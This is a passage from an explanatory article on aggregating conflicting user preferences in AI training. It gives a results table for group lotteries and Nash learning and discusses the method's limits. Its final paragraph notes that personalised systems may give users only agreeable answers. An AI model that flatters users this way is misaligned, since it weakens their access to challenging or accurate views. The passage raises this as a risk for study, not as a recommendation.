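|---|---|---|
| Group lotteries | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance for every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the coffees, both methods that learned one lottery for everyone raised average utility but left the worst-off group with a higher distortion than no training did. Giving every answer an equal chance did much worse on the sky question because two of the six answers were wrong.

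These results probably overstate how well the method works. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at a reserved sample, and a language model playing different personas supplied the ratings for the sky question. The algorithm also chose among a few fixed options, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work for a language model writing new responses.

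Personalisation isn't always desirable, even when it works. A user who only gets agreeable answers may encounter fewer challenges to their views, and Halpern and colleagues cite calls to limit personalisation. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In those cases, developers still have to choose a rule for combining conflicting preferences.
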